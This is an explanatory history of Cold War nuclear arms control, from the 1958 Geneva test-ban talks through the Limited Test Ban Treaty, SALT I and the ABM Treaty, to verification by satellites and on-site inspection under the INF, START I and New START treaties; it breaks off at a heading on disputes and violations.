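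In July and August 1958 experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect violations of a test ban. Their governments had asked them only for a technical report. Nogee thinks this narrow task may explain why they succeeded, whereas a conference later that year on preventing surprise attack gave up after thirty sessions. The experts designed a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships, with aircraft to sample the air.

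Underground tests were the hardest to identify because rock traps the debris and the shock resembles a small earthquake. To tell them apart, seismologists looked at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station first records a push, whereas an earthquake pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. If the signal is weak, background noise hides that first movement. The experts thought their network could identify about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 doubtful events a year for inspectors to investigate on site.

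The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958, and within days all three had stopped testing. But American underground tests that October had produced weaker signals than the experts had expected. In January 1959 the American delegation presented these data, which implied that the network would perform about as well on 20-kiloton explosions as the experts had promised for 5-kiloton ones. Soviet negotiators suspected the Americans of reopening a settled question. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb inside a very large cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Digging such a cavity in secret would have been difficult, but the possibility gave opponents of a ban an objection based on a problem that no practical network could fully overcome.

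One possible compromise was to ban only some kinds of tests. In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested starting with tests in the atmosphere, but Khrushchev refused because testing would continue elsewhere. Coolidge's group also preferred a ban that left out underground tests. In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed a ban that would cover underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, thought to correspond to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold the next month, on condition that all parties also suspended smaller tests. Leaders hoped to settle the remaining issues at a Paris summit in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals, and the summit collapsed.

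The main issue left was how many inspections each side could make a year. In 1960 the United States wanted 20 on Soviet territory, based on the expected number of doubtful events. Soviet officials maintained that existing instruments were good enough, and offered three inspections as a political concession.

The value of extra inspections depends heavily on the seismic instruments. Suppose the instruments leave 100 doubtful events in a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven inspections would have about a 31 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and three would have about a 14 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the doubtful events to 20, including the same five tests, three inspections would have a 60 per cent chance. Real inspectors would choose sites better than at random, but improving the instruments could still matter more than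 raising the number of inspections from three to seven.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the following month exploded the largest bomb ever tested, of about 50 megatons. The United States also resumed testing. In November Soviet negotiators withdrew their offer of inspections. The Soviet Union then rejected two draft treaties that the United States and Britain proposed in August 1962. One would have banned all tests, with inspections, and the other would have banned all tests except those underground, without inspections.

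Two months later the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before Khrushchev agreed to remove them. In December 1962 he wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said this would be enough, but Dean denied it. The Americans first asked for eight to ten and in February 1963 came down to seven. Khrushchev would not go above three. In April he told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three and that the Americans had then made him look foolish by asking for more. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators already thought seven too few. The two sides had not even agreed how large an area an inspection team could search.

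On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. Underground tests stayed legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The treaty has no inspectors, so each party relies on its own instruments to detect violations.

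The text was much like the one Moscow had rejected eleven months earlier, so it was mainly the Soviet attitude that had changed. The Cuban crisis cannot be the only explanation, because the quarrel over inspections continued for months afterwards. In *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) link Soviet policy to wider pressures, including the quarrel with China and the cost of the arms race, but warn that their evidence on motives is circumstantial. Both superpowers had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by stopping. American reconnaissance satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so there was less left for secrecy to protect.

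The treaty ended most of the fallout, as the public had demanded. But the parties set its limits according to what they could check, with little regard for which tests mattered most for new weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. The American case for holding out for seven inspections therefore looks weak in hindsight. A complete ban with three inspections might have let a Soviet government hide a few small tests a year, whereas the treaty let both governments legally conduct hundreds, of any size they could contain underground. However, Kennedy might not have got a complete ban with three inspections through the Senate, and Khrushchev never had to show that he would allow them.

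## How was the first limit on strategic weapons reached?

The test ban did not limit how many weapons either side could have, and the first agreement that did took almost nine more years. The Soviet Union would not accept a freeze while it was far behind. By the time it had caught up in missile launchers, the United States had stopped adding them, and both governments wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences. In May 1972 they agreed to keep those defences very small and to freeze missile launchers at unequal numbers. The United States accepted the lower numbers because it had more warheads and bombers, which the freeze did not cover.

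### Johnson's offers

In January 1964, at a disarmament conference in Geneva, the United States proposed freezing strategic weapons at existing levels, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The freeze would have made the American lead permanent, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based mainly on American records.

Two Soviet programmes led President Johnson to try again in 1966. The missile defence around Moscow put him under pressure to build an American one, and the Soviet Union was building ICBM launchers faster than American intelligence had expected. In December his adviser Llewellyn Thompson suggested to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the two countries discuss freezing both offensive and defensive weapons. Johnson proposed the same thing to the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, in a letter in January 1967.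 Kosygin agreed in principle five weeks later, but no talks followed.

Kosygin came to the United Nations that June, after the Six-Day War, and the two men met in Glassboro, a small town in New Jersey. Whenever Johnson raised strategic weapons, Kosygin stonewalled or changed the subject. Dobrynin later wrote that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had not authorised him to bargain. Kieninger adds that Soviet leaders wanted to reach parity before they negotiated. Johnson then approved Sentinel, a thin missile defence he had hoped an agreement would make unnecessary.

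The Soviet Union was closing the gap quickly. In December 1966 McNamara told Johnson to expect at most about 550 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1968. A White House memorandum described in the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixons Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) put the actual number for 1968 at 900. The forecast was far too low, although American forecasters are better known for exaggerating Soviet forces.

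In June 1968 Kosygin wrote that his government was ready to exchange views on strategic weapons "more concretely". By August American officials had agreed on a basic proposal, instructions for the delegation and an opening statement, according to a report published by the National Security Archive. On the night of 20 August, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson could not start the talks. He still hoped for a summit before he left office, but Richard Nixon, who won the November election, told Moscow that he would not be bound by anything Johnson signed. Clark Clifford, Johnson's last defence secretary, correctly predicted that the change of government would delay the talks by a year.

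The delay hurt the United States. A freeze in the autumn of 1968 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer ICBMs than the American total of 1,054. During the talks, the Soviet Union deployed about 200 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. But Moscow had already refused one freeze that would have left it behind, and it might have refused another.

### What each side wanted

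By 1969 the United States had stopped adding missiles and was preparing to put several warheads on many of those it had. The Vietnam War was expensive and was wearing out the public's patience. The historian Francis Gavin, whom Kieninger quotes, argues that Nixon knew Americans "did not have the stomach" for a faster arms race. An agreement could halt the growth of the Soviet force without stopping any US missile programme already under way.

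A few weeks before the final summit, Nixon told Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he "couldn't care less" about arms control. He would have preferred to regain superiority. He also hoped to use the talks to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, a policy that he and Kissinger called linkage. Dobrynin replied in February 1969 that his government saw no direct connection between the two subjects. Apart from its weapons supplies, Moscow had limited influence over North Vietnam's position in the peace talks.

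The Soviet Union wanted the United States to recognise parity. In May 1969 Dobrynin asked Thompson whether the new administration would insist on superiority. *SALT II*, from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, attributes Nixon's decision to negotiate to the arrival of parity, meaning that both sides had second-strike capability. Soviet leaders also cared about equal standing, so American attempts to restore a lead threatened the talks.

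Moscow's other main aim was to stop American missile defence. In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a system of up to twelve sites that would first protect ICBM silos, though he thought it might later protect cities. The Soviet Union had its own system around Moscow, but by August 1970 CIA analysts had concluded that Soviet leaders had scaled it back, probably because they recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm it. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) includes the CIA report alongside records from Nixon's White House.

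Those records also show that Kissinger had not accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that banning missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because a ban would leave the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president facing heavier retaliation would be as resolute in a crisis. But three years later he defended the ABM Treaty before Congress, arguing that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to build more missiles.

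Both sides worried about China. The Johnson and Nixon administrations had presented missile defence partly as protection against a small future Chinese force, and Kissinger thought the Soviet Union wanted to keep a limited defence for a similar reason. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. Nixon's announcement in July 1971 that he would visit Beijing gave Soviet leaders a reason to improve relations with Washington, and in October the American and Soviet governments announced a summit in Moscow. China probably affected the timing of that summit more than the terms of the agreements. Historians know much less about what Soviet leaders said to one another than about the American debate, so any account of Soviet motives is partly inference.

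### From Helsinki to the back channel

The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and later alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Gerard Smith, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, negotiated with Vladimir Semenov of the Soviet foreign ministry. In the first round they exchanged general views, partly because the US government had not settled its position.

In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to 1,710 missile launchers, the American total, and lowering the limit by 100 a year for seven years. The cuts would have fallen mainly on Soviet land-based missiles. The proposal also left out American "forward-based systems", the aircraft and other weapons stationed in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory. Thompson had warned Nixon that Moscow would never give up so many newly built missiles. The Soviet delegation rejected the plan.

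The same American package would have limited each side's missile defences to its capital, and the Soviet delegation quickly accepted that limit. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger had expected a refusal, which would have strengthened their case for Safeguard in Congress. The Soviet acceptance was awkward for the White House, because Congress was paying for sites to protect ICBM silos in North Dakota and Montana and had no plans to defend Washington.

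The administration spent more than a year backing away from its own offer. In August 1970 it proposed a choice between defending capitals and having no defences, and Moscow again chose capitals. In March 1971 it asked for four sites to protect American missiles while the Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow. Soviet negotiators found this absurd. The Americans then asked for three sites, and later two. Yet Kissinger's staff estimated that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten Minuteman missiles from the worst attack they thought possible in 1979. In August 1971 Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He kept asking for them because the administration had already requested the money from Congress and he thought they put pressure on Moscow.

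The two governments also disagreed about what to agree on first. The Soviet government wanted to begin with an agreement on missile defence, and in June 1970 it offered to sign one separately. Kissinger refused, because Safeguard was his best means of getting limits on Soviet missiles. But support for Safeguard was precarious, since the Senate had split evenly over the programme in August 1969 and only the vice president's vote had saved it.

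Kissinger had been meeting Dobrynin privately since February 1969. *Nixon and Arms Control*, published by the University of Virginia Press, describes a new offer that Kissinger took to the Soviet embassy on 9 January 1971. The United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union kept negotiating about offensive weapons and started no new ICBM launchers in the meantime. Kissinger and Nixon did not tell senior national security officials about these conversations. In late April, Dobrynin conceded that the two sides could discuss offensive limits before they had finished the ABM agreement.

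Early in May Semenov raised a similar package with Smith in Vienna. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin, accused him of bad faith and warned that Nixon would take it "as a personal affront". The White House wanted credit for the breakthrough. Kissinger also used the incident to press for a quick settlement, and on 20 May 1971 Nixon announced that the two governments would work out an ABM agreement together with some limits on offensive weapons. This meant giving up on a comprehensive agreement, and with it the best remaining chance to ban MIRVs.

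The back channel broke the deadlock. Kissinger got a freeze on launchers that the Soviet offer of 1970 had not included, and Dobrynin got the separate ABM treaty his government had wanted. But because Kissinger worked without the delegation's experts, he made at least one serious mistake. He went along, almost casually, with Dobrynin's wish to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze, and other American officials were angry when they found out. The delegations negotiated most of the treaty text over the following year.

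The war in Vietnam nearly prevented the signing. North Vietnam launched a major offensive in the spring of 1972, and Nixon considered cancelling the summit. Early in May he ordered the Navy to mine the harbour at Haiphong, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow on 22 May. Kissinger had reported after a secret visit to Moscow in April that their aims for the summit went "far beyond Vietnam", and their willingness to go ahead supports his report.

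### The terms

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. The treaty had no time limit, whereas the freeze on offensive missiles was to last five years. These were the main numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors | 100 per site | 100 per site |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
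| SLBM launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers, maximum if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Each country could defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos. Each site could have a radius of 150 kilometres, and their centres had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that the two could not merge into a regional shield. The treaty also restricted radars because, as the State Department (1972) explained to Nixon, large ones could form the base for a national defence. The treaty banned developing defensive systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Neither country could deploy a fixed system using new technology, such as lasers, without amending the treaty. The United States had to abandon the site it had begun in Montana.

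The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting new ICBM silos after 1 July 1972. They could modernise their missiles, but could not turn silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones or enlarge any silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. This still allowed substantial growth, since a silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has about 52 per cent more volume. The delegations never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile. They also failed to agree on a ban on mobile ICBMs, so the Americans declared that they would consider deploying such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

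Sources give two figures for the Soviet ICBM ceiling. Kieninger gives 1,607 without explaining it, while the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* and a 1973 NATO document give 1,618. The agreement itself contains no ICBM number. It froze existing launchers and allowed each side to finish those already under construction, so the Soviet ceiling was the sum of the two. Four days before the signing, CIA analysts counted 1,527 operational Soviet launchers and 91 under construction (*Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers*, 1972). That makes 1,618 the correct figure for the ceiling as the United States understood it. It is an American estimate because the agreement did not require Moscow to declare its numbers.

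The Soviet submarine allowance was generous. The starting level of 740 covered launchers on nuclear-powered submarines, operational or under construction. The same CIA count gives a best estimate of 612 launchers on modern submarines and 30 on older nuclear-powered ones, nearly 100 fewer than the starting level. To go from 740 to 950, the Soviet Union had to retire an older launcher for each new one. It had 209 older ICBM launchers, one short of the 210 it would need. Retiring them all would have cut its ICBM force to about 1,400, so it could not reach both the ICBM and submarine ceilings at once. The United States could likewise exchange 54 old ICBM launchers for 54 more submarine launchers.

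The freeze left out bombers, cruise missiles, forward-based aircraft, British and French forces, and the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union had conceded on forward-based systems for the time being, but it did not accept that allied forces were irrelevant. Semenov declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. Since the United States had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, that left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. He said the Soviet Union could add submarines of its own if the allies exceeded the number they already had in service or under construction. Smith rejected the claim, and rejected it again after Semenov repeated it on the day of the signing. Smith also warned that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could be grounds for the United States to leave the ABM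 Treaty.

### Why the United States accepted lower ceilings

The starting levels gave the Soviet Union 2,358 missile launchers to the American 1,710, a lead of 38 per cent. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, defended this gap in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. He wrote that, because of MIRVs, the permitted American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. That works out to about 3.5 warheads per American missile and 1.6 per Soviet one.

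The Americans also had far more bombers, with 576 in 1969. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* lists 195 Soviet bombers and tankers for October 1972. American missiles were also more accurate. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that American warheads could land within a quarter of a mile of the target and Soviet ones within half a mile. Because blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, a warhead that misses by twice as much needs eight times the yield to put the same pressure on a silo. Soviet designers compensated with large missiles. These gave the Soviet Union a lead in throw weight, the payload a missile can carry, and the agreement left that lead in place.

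The agreement protected the Soviet lead in launchers for five years but did not protect the American lead in warheads or accuracy. Once the Soviet Union put MIRVs on its larger missiles, it could catch up in warheads while keeping its lead in launchers. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would still last through the five-year term.

The state of the two building programmes gave him a stronger argument. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of notes attributed to his office, points out that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers and could not have a new missile submarine before 1978, even with maximum effort. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was producing eight or nine submarines a year. On this view, the United States gave up nothing it could have built in the period and stopped the Soviet lead from growing.

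It is less clear how much the freeze prevented. According to the notes, Soviet leaders might not have planned to exceed their existing number of ICBMs, and CIA analysts judged later in 1972 that the large ICBM programmes had "run their course". The submarine limit was also loose. In May 1972 the Soviet Union had 26 to 28 modern missile submarines in service and, adding eight or nine a year, would have taken about four years to reach the limit of 62. Under these terms, Moscow therefore gave up little that it was likely to build before 1977, which helps to explain why it accepted them. Washington still gained some protection in case Soviet plans were larger than its analysts thought.

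### Ratification and the Jackson amendment

The ABM Treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which approved it 88 to 2 in August 1972. Because the freeze was limited in scope and time, the State Department recommended sending it to both houses for a joint resolution.

The unequal numbers were hard to defend in public. The obvious defence was that the Soviet Union had an active building programme and the United States did not. The day before the signing, Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, warned Haig that this argument was "a loser" with all but the most sophisticated 5 per cent of Americans, because people would ask why the United States had no such programme. In testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), one witness told Congress that the case for the agreements was "basically promissory". He said supporters were admitting defects in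 the hope that later agreements would be better for the United States.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured high defence spending, turned this discontent into an amendment to the joint resolution. In it, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below Soviet levels. This was only a request, but it had great political force because the next agreement would be a treaty and would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Nixon even let Jackson choose General Edward Rowny to represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, at the next round of talks.

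Jackson was right that an unequal ceiling might be acceptable for five years while other advantages offset it, but that a permanent one would outlast them. Equal ceilings also posed problems. Officials preparing for SALT II started from equal totals of missiles and bombers and considered ceilings of about 1,500, 2,200 and 2,500. The highest matched the Soviet total and would be the easiest to negotiate, but the United States would have had to build about 300 more missiles or bombers to reach it, and Kissinger was not sure that Congress would pay for them. A ceiling of 2,200, the American level, would require cuts that he doubted the Soviet Union would accept.

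Nixon probably had an easier time than a more dovish president would have, because he had built his career on opposing communism and few people suspected him of being soft on Moscow. In survey experiments by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, published in 2019, Americans responded more favourably to a conciliatory move towards a rival when a hawkish president made it than when a dovish one did. One explanation is that voters expect a dove to seek agreement whatever the terms, so a hawk's support is better evidence that the policy is wise. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), argue that dovish presidents must offer hawks in Congress more, often extra defence spending, to win approval for an arms treaty.

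SALT I only partly fits this argument, because Nixon also had to make a concession to the Joint Chiefs, who made their support conditional on continued research and development of new strategic weapons. The later failure of SALT II under Jimmy Carter, who had a more dovish reputation, is weak evidence for the argument, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 would have made ratification difficult for any president.

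Congress finished approving the freeze on 30 September 1972, and both agreements took effect on 3 October. The negotiators met again in Geneva on 21 November to begin SALT II.

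## How could each side check the other without trusting it?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union avoided their long dispute over inspection by signing agreements that did not require inspectors. Each side would monitor the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, and both promised not to interfere. This worked because the agreements limited large, fixed objects that a camera in orbit could count. From 1987 the two governments also admitted inspectors to missile bases and to the gates of missile factories. These methods exposed the most serious breaches that have become public, but violators did not always stop after they were caught.

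### How launchers became countable

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs faster than the United States. The Soviets had successfully tested one in August 1957, and Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, but American intelligence had little idea how many he had. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, traces the belief in this "missile gap" to Soviet secrecy and deception, poor information, biased analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests.

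During the missile gap scare, American analysts began to focus on counting Soviet launchers. CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) describes two estimates, planned for late 1959, that projected the number of launchers and treated the total number of missiles as secondary. A stored missile adds nothing to the first salvo unless a launcher is free for it. Analysts had been counting launchers for a decade by the time SALT negotiators chose them as their unit.

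Better information came first from U-2 aircraft and then from satellites. In August 1960 the United States recovered film from a Corona satellite for the first time. The satellite dropped its film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in midair. That one satellite mission photographed over 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all previous U-2 flights combined.

Analysts used photographs of the Soviet test range to learn what a launch site looked like, then searched for the same layout elsewhere. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they thought ICBMs were most likely to be. Two of the five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes they had found were in places they had never suspected, and many suspected places had none. They concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States (Office of the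 Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961), which meant that the missile gap favoured the United States.

Air Force intelligence disagreed, putting the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and expecting about 250 by mid-1963, whereas the other agencies expected 75 to 125. An October 1963 estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, put the number in operation at 105 to 120, so the other agencies had been about right. By October 1972 analysts were confident enough to give single figures instead of ranges. For example, a report released by The Black Vault lists 516 Soviet submarine launchers.

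Photographs of a silo reveal little about what its missile can do, so both sides also watched test flights. During a test, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to its designers, and foreign listening posts can record the signal. Radars can follow the missile and the objects it releases, which shows how many warheads it can carry. A government has to fly a missile repeatedly to make it reliable, and these flights are very hard to hide.

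### The clauses of 1972

American negotiators had demanded inspection on Soviet territory since 1946. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) describes how they dropped that demand. In 1965 some officials were arguing that the United States could verify limits on launchers from outside Soviet territory. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, said so publicly in October 1967, and by the following summer the government privately agreed. But it kept asking for inspections until 1970, when the Soviet Union flatly refused.

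Soviet attitudes to satellites had changed too. In 1960 Soviet spokesmen called spying from orbit unlawful, but in July 1963 Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in verifying a test ban.

Article XII of the ABM Treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, sets out three rules, and the *Interim Agreement* repeats them almost word for word:

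1. Each party uses its own national technical means to check compliance, in a way consistent with international law.
2. Neither party interferes with the other's means. Jamming or attacking a satellite that was checking compliance would therefore break the treaty.
3. Neither party uses "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification".

The negotiators never defined "national technical means". Soviet officials said in 1970 that they distinguished such means from espionage, such as the U-2 flights, but they did not put the distinction into the text. American negotiators chose not to press them. The United States had its own reason to be vague, because it did not officially admit to having reconnaissance satellites until October 1978, six years after the treaty began protecting them.

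The ban on concealment exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always worked on submarines under cover could continue to do so. This worried the American delegation, which declared on 20 May 1972 that it attached particular importance to applying the ban to submarines being fitted out or in their berths. The Soviet Union did not sign that declaration, and Perry reports that Americans later thought the Soviets had taken unfair advantage of the exemption.

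Such one-sided statements gave weak protection. When Senator Jackson suggested in 1975 that changes to Soviet ICBMs were a "clear violation", James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, replied that they violated an American interpretation of an American statement, and that he was "not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets".

Article XIII provided for a Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes, which the two governments set up in December 1972. Either side could use it to ask about an ambiguous activity, volunteer an explanation or report accidental interference with its satellites. The commission also worked out how to dismantle old weapons. Under the freeze, for example, a side replacing old launchers with new submarine ones had to start dismantling the old ones when the new submarine began its sea trials, which the other side could see.

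The commission gave each side a way to raise a problem without making a public accusation, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that it could not impose sanctions. Avoiding public accusations was useful because the evidence behind them can reveal how good a country's satellites are. Perry notes that the American arms control agency openly asked whether exposing a violation was always worth compromising the source.

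### Counting what satellites could see

Shearer (1984), in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, calls launchers "surrogates" for the warheads that satellites could not see. The agreements did not limit what satellites could not count, so both sides could build as many missiles and warheads as they liked, store old missiles and, in principle, reload a silo after firing. Shearer, an Air Force colonel, thought reloading favoured the Soviet Union because many of its ICBMs used "cold launch", in which gas pushes the missile out of the silo before the engine ignites. This leaves the silo in better condition for another missile.

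The negotiators used the same approach for radars. A large radar built to give early warning of an attack may also be able to guide interceptors, and photographs cannot show which use its owner intends. The ABM Treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could still give warning but would be badly placed to help defend the interior. Each side could check the location and direction of the other's radars by satellite, and would have plenty of time to object because large radars take years to build.

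The method worked less well for weapons without large, fixed launchers. By 1977 American officials worried that the Soviet Union could quickly convert the SS-20, a mobile missile of intermediate range, into an ICBM. They also argued about whether the Backfire bomber had the range to count as strategic. Satellites could find both weapons but couldn't show how quickly the missile could be converted or how far the bomber could fly.

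MIRVs were harder to check. At Vladivostok in 1974, the two governments had agreed that each could have up to 1,320 MIRV systems, according to a text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). To apply that ceiling, the SALT II negotiators wrote a counting rule based on test flights. If a country had developed and tested a launcher for MIRVed missiles, all its launchers of that type counted as MIRVed, according to the wording quoted in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*. If a country had 100 such silos and put single-warhead missiles in 40 of them, all 100 would still count toward the ceiling.

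A related rule limited the number of warheads on each missile. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of missile than that type had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. The Soviet SS-18 had been tested with ten, so ten was its legal maximum, although it was large enough to carry many more. American analysts who counted 100 SS-18 silos could therefore assume at most 1,000 warheads without looking inside any of them. The Soviet Union could have added an eleventh warhead, but to be confident that the new arrangement worked, it would have had to run a test within view of American radars.

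A drawback of these rules, Shearer points out, is that a government gained nothing under the ceilings by replacing a ten-warhead missile with a single-warhead one, because the launcher count stayed the same. The negotiators of START I still used such rules.

### Letting inspectors in

The Soviet Union had not always refused inspection. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* cites a survey of past proposals in which 6 of the 9 Soviet proposals and 20 of the 22 American ones included some form of intrusive monitoring. Both governments made some of these offers expecting a refusal, so the figures are weak evidence of what either would have accepted. American companies also had secrets to protect. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

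The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first of these agreements to let the two countries inspect each other's missile forces. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the system that this treaty, START I and New START shared. Each side declared how many weapons of each type it had at each site, and notified the other when it destroyed any. Inspectors visited declared sites to check the figures, mostly by counting and measuring. They did not search for secret sites, so each side still relied on satellites and spies to find those.

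Detailed declarations were easier to check. An American inspector at one Russian base could not tell whether a national missile total was false, but could expose a false figure for that base in a single visit. A government that wanted to cheat would also have to keep a much larger set of false figures consistent.

The INF Treaty and START I also provided for permanent monitoring outside three missile plants in total. Thirty monitors lived near each plant and watched its perimeter but could not enter. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated gates, or portals, where monitors could measure it, weigh it and, if necessary, X-ray it. These checks were needed at the Soviet plant at Votkinsk because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling a similar but permitted ICBM, the SS-25.

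START I extended inspection to strategic weapons and protected the monitoring of test flights. It banned governments from encrypting telemetry, jamming foreign receivers, sending the signal in a narrow beam or storing the data in a capsule that fell to the ground. Each side could make 11 exceptions a year for encryption or capsules.

New START combined START I's many kinds of inspection into two and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country, which left little time to hide anything. At ten of these inspections, they could choose a deployed missile and count the warheads on it. The host put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

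| | SALT I (1972) | INF Treaty (1987) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, radars and listening posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data for each site, with notifications | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On-site inspections | None | Yes | Yes, of many kinds | Yes, of two kinds |
| Monitors outside missile plants | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| Treatment of warheads | No limit | Missiles banned, warheads kept | Fixed number for each missile type | Actual number declared for each missile |

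Ten warhead counts a year are enough to discourage large-scale cheating but not small-scale cheating. If a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten counts on randomly chosen missiles would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one missile with extra warheads. If only 2 per cent of the missiles had them, the chance would fall to 18 per cent.

Verification sometimes became less strict. New START dropped the monitors outside missile plants, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful. But it kept an exchange of telemetry that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, considered unnecessary for checking compliance. She wrote that some senators were determined to have it because it had been so important to START I.

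Governments also kept others from seeing their forces too clearly. Under START I, a country could suspend almost the whole inspection system in a crisis so it could scatter its missiles and bombers to safety.

### Why governments accept strict or light monitoring

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) draws on a catalogue of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that governments are more likely to reach agreements when changes in the other side's domestic politics, such as a new leader or public unrest, might alter its foreign policy. This volatility makes a government less sure of its previous judgement of the other side, and how that government responds depends on what the judgement was.

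Suppose a government sees no point in an agreement because it is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat. If the rival then gets a new leader and the estimate falls to 60 per cent, the government still expects cheating, but an agreement might now be worth the risk if inspectors can catch violations early. Vaynman calls this "risking", and it leads to intensive monitoring. A government that had trusted its rival to show restraint without a written agreement, but begins to doubt it, "hedges" with a formal agreement and light monitoring, such as self-reporting, which gives some reassurance.

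The INF Treaty fits the first path well. On 10 September 1987 President Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel room to settle how much verification to demand. They argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Each side had reason to think the other might be changing, but neither could be sure.

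Another plausible explanation for the case is that Gorbachev wanted to end an expensive competition and was willing to accept inspectors to do it. Vaynman claims that uncertainty helps even when nobody knows whether the new leader is a reformer, but one treaty signed with a reformer cannot test that. SALT I also fits her account poorly, because two governments that deeply distrusted each other reached an agreement without inspections. A possible answer is that satellites already provided fairly strict monitoring while exposing few additional secrets. If so, technology explains the form of that agreement at least as well as politics does.

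### Disputes and violations

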